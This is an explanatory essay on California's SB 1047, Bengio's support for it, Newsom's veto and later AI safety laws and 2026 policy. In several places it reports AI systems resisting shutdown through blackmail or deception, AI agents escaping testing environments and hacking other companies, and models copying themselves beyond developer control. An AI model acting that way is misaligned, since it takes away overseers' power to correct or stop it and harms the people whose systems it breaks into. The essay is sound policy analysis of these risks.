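Both of Bengio's pieces predate the amended texts. He had called the stronger, earlier version the bare minimum, but he continued to support the bill after it was weakened. The op-ed suggests he thought the essential parts had survived, since he asked only that amendments keep to the bill's spirit, though "bare minimum" may instead have been partly rhetorical.

Wiener's office described the op-ed as published "today" in its announcements of both final votes, which could make it seem like a later article. Some accounts also attribute a September letter from AI company employees to Bengio, probably by mistake. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the letter, and names Hinton but not Bengio among the signatories. The bill's sponsors,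 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted Bengio among more than 70 academic supporters in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), and listed the employees separately.

### Would it have harmed start-ups?

Li (2024) argued that SB 1047 would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She wrote that no developer, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs", can predict every use of a model, so developers would become defensive and build less. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a similar case in a letter to Wiener, warning of lost investment and arbitrary obstacles.

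Bengio replied that models costing over $100 million were out of reach for all but the largest start-ups. He was clearly right about direct costs, as the two smaller companies in the example show. Li also described the threshold as computing power or cost, but a model had to exceed both. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care over critical harms and held them responsible only if their model had caused or materially enabled one, not for every misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) nevertheless told Newsom in September that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability", which is hard to reconcile with that standard.

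A better objection was that the bill could hurt start-ups indirectly, because they often build on models trained by larger companies and would suffer if those companies withheld a model or raised its price. Zac Henderson, an adviser quoted by UC Law SF (2024), worried that the paperwork would reduce competition in a field that huge companies already dominated. Yacine Jernite of the AI platform Hugging Face told Goldman that public bodies, charities and groups of researchers also trained large models. Li similarly feared that the law would cover universities if governments gave them enough money to catch up. But a university's $100 million model could be as dangerous as a company's, and a project with that budget could presumably afford to test it.

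### Open-weight models and the shutdown duty

Li's objection about open-weight models depended mostly on the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch". She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might delete, and that students would lose the models they study.

This was a misreading of the bill. A full shutdown meant stopping a model's training and the copies that its developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. TIME reported the day after Li's op-ed that the then-current version of the bill included this exemption, and Bengio pointed out that lawmakers had written it to make compliance possible for open-source developers.

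The exemption also shows how little the shutdown duty could do about the danger Bengio feared most. If a model copied itself to computers elsewhere, those copies would be outside the developer's control, so the duty as defined would not cover them. The developer would have to report the escape, but the state could not switch the copies off either.

SB 1047's main constraint on open-weight models was its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Since publication can't be undone, a company would have had to be confident in advance that people couldn't remove the model's safeguards. Bengio wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models far more advanced than those of 2024. He gave the example of an open model that nobody could recall, even though people were using it to generate child sexual abuse images in breach of its terms of use. He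 wanted a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, to decide how much risk was acceptable.

So the bill might well have prevented developers from publishing a sufficiently capable model. Critics were right that it could restrict open-weight development, but wrong about how it would do so and, at least in 2024, about how many models it would affect.

### Were the risks too speculative?

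Some investors said that the bill addressed "science fiction scenarios". Bengio and colleagues replied that the risks were uncertain in their timing and exact nature, but probable enough to justify testing. They added that if the dangers were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies could still reasonably object, because they would have to pay for audits and documentation even if no disaster ever happened. Even so, the case for prudence was stronger for this bill than for licensing, because the bill demanded less.

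House Science Committee Democrats wrote that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". A developer might run every available test and still not know whether its model was safe. The bill partly addressed this by requiring reasonable care instead of proof, and by letting the state issue guidance as the science improved. But a court would judge a company's protocol partly by comparing it with those of its competitors, and that comparison would offer little protection if the whole industry tested badly.

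Li also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes (fake images and recordings of real people). Wiener told Goldman that other California bills covered these problems and that one bill could not do everything.

### Should it have been left to Congress?

OpenAI (2024) argued for federal law in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that weapons risks were a matter of national security, and that federal agencies had expertise a state could not match. He argued that if states competed for the few available experts, both state and federal government would be weaker. Kwon also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

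Bengio had already accepted part of this, saying in the letter and the op-ed that he would prefer federal regulation but that Congress was gridlocked. The Supreme Court had also just ended *Chevron* deference, the practice by which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which left federal regulators with less power to act on old statutes. Bengio and colleagues noted that companies threatening to leave could not avoid the bill by moving their headquarters, because it applied to any developer doing business in California. They would have to give up customers in the world's fifth-largest economy.

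Kwon's point about expertise has some force. The attorney general's office would have had to judge evidence about pathogens and cyberattacks, and the nine-member board approving the state's guidance would have had only one weapons expert. But the bill would have required developers to consider federal guidance, and it would not have applied where federal law overrode it. The alternatives Kwon named were also much weaker. OpenAI had endorsed three bills in Congress that would have backed a federal AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. As Kwon described them, none would have required a company to test a model before release. More than two years later, Congress was still debating bills that would require such testing.

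### Who grades the homework?

In the op-ed, Bengio praised the bill for relying on developers to assess their own risks, but in the next paragraph he wrote that society cannot let companies "grade their own homework".

The annual audit would partly resolve this, because a company could no longer write an impressive safety policy and quietly ignore it. An auditor would see unredacted documents and report any failure to comply, and the company would have to publish a redacted version of the report. Auditors who knowingly misled the public could face penalties. Herbert Lin, a Stanford security scholar who supported the bill, described the approach in *California's AI safety bill is under fire* as one in which industry would define reasonable care and government would make sure that companies did what they had said.

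But the company would still choose the tests, interpret the results, decide whether the remaining risk was reasonable and hire the auditor. The auditor would not have to repeat the tests and could not block a release, and a yearly audit might come months after a dangerous model had reached the public. Only a court could overrule the company's judgement. Bengio compared AI with medicines and aircraft, which regulators approve before anyone can sell them, but that comparison supports a licensing system better than it supports SB 1047.

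### How the bill compared with his 2023 requests

The bill included versions, usually milder, of several of the twelve measures Bengio proposed to the Senate, but almost nothing that matched his larger requests for research.

| Bengio's request in 2023 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Licences for developers of highly capable systems | None |
| Bans on some systems until there is evidence of safety | No release at unreasonable risk, which the developer judges first |
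| Independent audits before and after release | Annual audits from 2026, with none required before release |
| Registration above a computing threshold | Statements to the attorney general, and identity checks on large cloud customers |
| A single national AI agency | The state attorney general, an existing state agency and a new board |
| As much money for safety as for capabilities | No spending requirement |
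| International laboratories for countermeasures | None |

Bengio had told the Senate that licensing was necessary. In August 2024 he and his co-signatories argued to lawmakers in the bill's favour that it was "remarkably light-touch", citing the fact that it required neither licences nor government permission before training or release. Neither the letter nor the op-ed mentioned his earlier request for licensing. He may still have wanted licences, since he called the bill a first step, and a state bill facing this much opposition was unlikely to include them.

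The bill went further than his 2023 list by including protection for whistleblowers. Bengio and colleagues strongly endorsed those provisions, citing employees' accounts of "reckless" development at some leading companies.

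## Why was SB 1047 vetoed, how did Bengio respond, and what followed?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, arguing that it regulated AI models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. Bengio appears to have published no direct reply, but he went on to support two milder California bills. Newsom signed one of them, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. He signed the other, SB 813, in September 2026 after a series of incidents involving AI agents. His administration then proposed controls that go beyond those in SB 1047.

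### Newsom's reasons and the replies

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that small, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, so a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He had a point about the threshold, since a company that trained a dangerous model for $40 million would have had no duties under the bill. But this is a reason to add rules for small models, and is a reason to reject rules for large ones only if the bill would have made people careless.

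Many supporters didn't believe this was his real reason. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz recalled on the blog thezvi that Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks earlier, and argued that a broader bill would have been more likely to fail. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while lawmakers could still amend the text.

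Newsom also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a risky setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Mowshowitz replied that the bill set no rules for particular functions, only for whether a model was safe to release. He argued that people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and that rules about use can't restrain someone who has downloaded the weights and is willing to break the law.

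The two approaches suit different dangers. A small program can do harm when a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan, so a law about uses makes sense there. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous because of that ability, and a regulator who waits for a harmful use may act too late. SB 1047 dealt only with mass casualties and comparable damage, so Newsom was largely asking for a different law.

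Newsom's remaining objection was about evidence. He wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading researchers had helped to write it. This is a weak answer, since expert support isn't empirical evidence, and Bengio's own case rested partly on caution about risks nobody had yet observed. Newsom conceded that California should not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress. In this he disagreed with OpenAI, which had wanted the matter left to federal law.

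Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the technology industry had lobbied intensely for a veto. At a Salesforce conference in mid-September, Newsom listened backstage while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Mowshowitz suspected that lobbying or presidential ambitions led to the veto, but he could only infer this.

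Share prices offer some evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would have crippled American AI. On 17 September the bill's chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46% to 20%, but Mowshowitz found no substantial movement in technology share prices that day or on the first trading day after the veto. If investors had feared great damage from the bill, shares in a chipmaker such as Nvidia should have risen. Share prices provide little evidence about start-ups, most of which aren't listed.

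John Bailey defended the veto in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* (2024). He thought a cautious start, grounded in research and consensus, could produce more pragmatic safety rules.

### What Bengio said and did after the veto

The bill's sponsors offered journalists interviews with Bengio on the day of the veto, and Wiener's press release mentioned Bengio's Fortune op-ed, but neither quoted him on Newsom's decision. Wiener's release also quoted Hinton, but on the bill rather than the veto. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, responded directly in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024), saying the decision reinforced companies' belief that they were accountable to no one. There is no good reason to attribute any of these reactions to Bengio, even though he had also supported the bill.

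Bengio continued to make his case in Sacramento. His slides for a California Assembly committee, *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, told members that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly aimed to build AI that equals or exceeds people on all cognitive tasks. A paper by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, on the problem Newsom had raised. According to the report, measures taken on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. This comes closest to answering the veto message, though the report was not written as a response to it.

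In April 2025 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig, who had together urged Newsom to support SB 1047, signed an open letter published by the organisation Fathom (2025) supporting SB 813. Under the bill, the state attorney general would accredit independent bodies to write safety standards and assess developers against them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain certain legal protections.

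The scheme was voluntary, unlike the compulsory audits Bengio had requested in 2023. A reckless company could stay out, and he had wanted SB 1047 to solve that problem. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to a scholar at a free-market think tank, and they acknowledged that they might disagree about what else was needed. So Bengio's signature shows that he thought the scheme was worth having, but not that he had given up on legal duties.

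### The expert group and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that three academics would help develop California's next rules. One was Fei-Fei Li, who had attacked SB 1047 in Fortune. The others were Tino Cuéllar, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee on computing, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The recommendations for transparency and whistleblower protection in their group's June 2025 report clearly shaped SB 53, according to the United States Studies Centre. Wiener, who wrote both bills, described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law.

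Wiener announced the main amendments to SB 53 on 9 July 2025, shortly after the US Senate dropped a plan to block state AI laws for ten years. In a press release by Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, Bengio cited recent evidence that frontier systems could blackmail and cheat to avoid being shut down or to reach other goals. He said that by advancing the bill, California would be "taking a step towards addressing these severe and potentially irreversible harms".

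That is a modest endorsement. He had called SB 1047 the bare minimum, and SB 53 required less. His statement predates the law by almost three months, and he does not seem to have commented publicly on the final version.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Written before training and published with redactions | Published by large developers, which must follow it |
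| **Release** | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No prohibition |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protected | Protected if their job involves managing critical safety risks |
| **Independent audits** | Every year | None |
| **Shutdown** | Developers must be able to stop the copies they control | None |
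| **Penalties** | Fines linked to training cost, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

If a company spent $150 million training a model and then ignored its own safety framework, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $15 million for a first violation, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million, less than 1% of the training cost, but the state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. SB 53 therefore makes it easier to punish a company for ignoring its framework, but the fine would barely affect a leading developer.

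Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom therefore signed a law with the same focus on size that he had criticised a year earlier. This suggests that he objected more to the severity of the duties than to the threshold, although by then he also had an expert report to rely on.

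SB 53's lighter duties also divided the industry. The United States Studies Centre reported that Anthropic backed the bill early, while OpenAI and Meta gave it soft support but warned about a patchwork of state laws. Industry lobby groups still opposed it. The Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Safety Newsletter #63* that the law would make California the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk. The center, whose sister organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, still called SB 53 the "weaker sequel".

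### California reconsiders audits and shutdown

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on auditing, which SB 53 had left out. SB 813 sets up a framework for certifying independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law by itself requires every frontier laboratory to undergo an audit.

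Newsom asked whether the state should do that in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September. He cited apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons, as well as AI agents that had defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed. The order told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and report on four possible changes to the law:

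- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large developers to carry out periodic audits;
- having such verifiers check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and testing regularly that it works;
- adding more loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report.

The last item fills a gap in SB 53. That law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without physically harming anyone could fall outside both rules. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed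 out that the governor was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

The order also set deadlines for implementing the new laws, giving the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for judging applications from verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 for a further set of duties, apparently the register of auditors. Until then, California will have no certified verifiers under its independent verification law.

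The recommendations were due on 16 November and appeared two days later. As Newsom's office summarised them in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

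The bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 let companies choose their own tests and required an annual audit. His administration now wanted the state to set the standards and outsiders to check compliance at every stage, which is much closer to what Bengio had asked Congress for. Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations, had signed the 2025 letter for SB 813 with Bengio.

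The power to order a shutdown attracted the most attention, for example in the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). A shutdown order would work well against a model that runs only on its developer's computers but, like the narrower duty in SB 1047, would do little about published weights or a copy that had escaped. These are recommendations, so nothing changes until the legislature amends the law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will have to decide whether to sign any such bill.

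### Federal policy and Bengio's requests in 2026

In September 2026 Bengio told AFP that AI was an international problem, like nuclear weapons, and that countries must govern it through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". He wanted every company, especially American ones, to comply with future restrictions, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had just begun work on their own standards body. Bengio's position allowed for such a body as long as companies could not opt out of the rules.

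These requests closely match what he told the Senate in 2023, but he now seems more doubtful about testing. In a July interview with GZERO Media (2026), he discussed why traditional safety tests might no longer be enough. This matters for the laws he had supported, since SB 1047 depended on developers being able to find dangerous behaviour before release.

Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026) reported that by November Bengio was criticising the lack of independent oversight and calling for public control. Later that month he gave CBS News an interview headlined "We're racing towards huge dangers" (2026).

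The day after Bengio spoke to AFP, Canada and Germany awarded CAN$300 million (about US$216 million) to LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. The joint funding resembles the multilateral research effort he had proposed to the senators in 2023, though it is far less than would be needed to match spending on AI capabilities. It also gives Bengio an institutional interest in any further public funding for AI safety that he calls for.

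Federal policy was developing in a less orderly way. In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that participation was voluntary and that the order gave officials no authority to block a launch.

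That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published its framework in October, so it was unclear which models were covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

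These licences differ from the ones Bengio had asked for, which would be backed by standards and independent audits. When the rules are secret, a company can't tell how to comply, and outsiders can't check whether officials are applying any standard.

Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in mid-September. Two weeks later, the White House issued another executive order and an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

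### Did rejecting the bill look like a mistake within a year?

In an August 2024 letter, Bengio, Hinton and two co-signatories predicted that rejecting SB 1047's basic measures would look more clearly mistaken within a year (Bengio and Hinton, 2024). That year ends in August 2025, or in late September 2025 if counted from the veto.

Some evidence from that period supports them. By the end of July 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their safeguards over the biological risks that Amodei had warned about. By then, Bengio could also cite experiments in which models had deceived people to avoid being shut down. The California legislature also passed SB 53, which revived SB 1047's provisions for published safety plans and whistleblower protection.

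But nothing on the scale of a critical harm had happened, and the two companies had added their safeguards without a California law requiring them. An opponent of the bill could fairly say that voluntary responsibility had worked as intended. The annual audits would not have begun until January 2026 anyway. SB 53 also gives some support to Bailey's defence of the veto, because it followed expert advice and won over companies that had fought SB 1047. Newsom did not say in 2025 that he had been wrong.

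Stronger evidence came in 2026, after the forecast's deadline. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and by November Newsom's office was referring to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments. The forecast was about a year too early but right about the direction. The best evidence is that Newsom, who had vetoed a shutdown requirement, was now asking for a stronger one.

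It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the incidents. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably have fallen well short of the bill's threshold for critical harm. The 72-hour reporting period would have started only when a developer learned of an incident, so it would not have helped with hacks that went unnoticed for months. The annual audits might have exposed weak containment earlier, but only if the company's own safety protocol had promised stronger containment.
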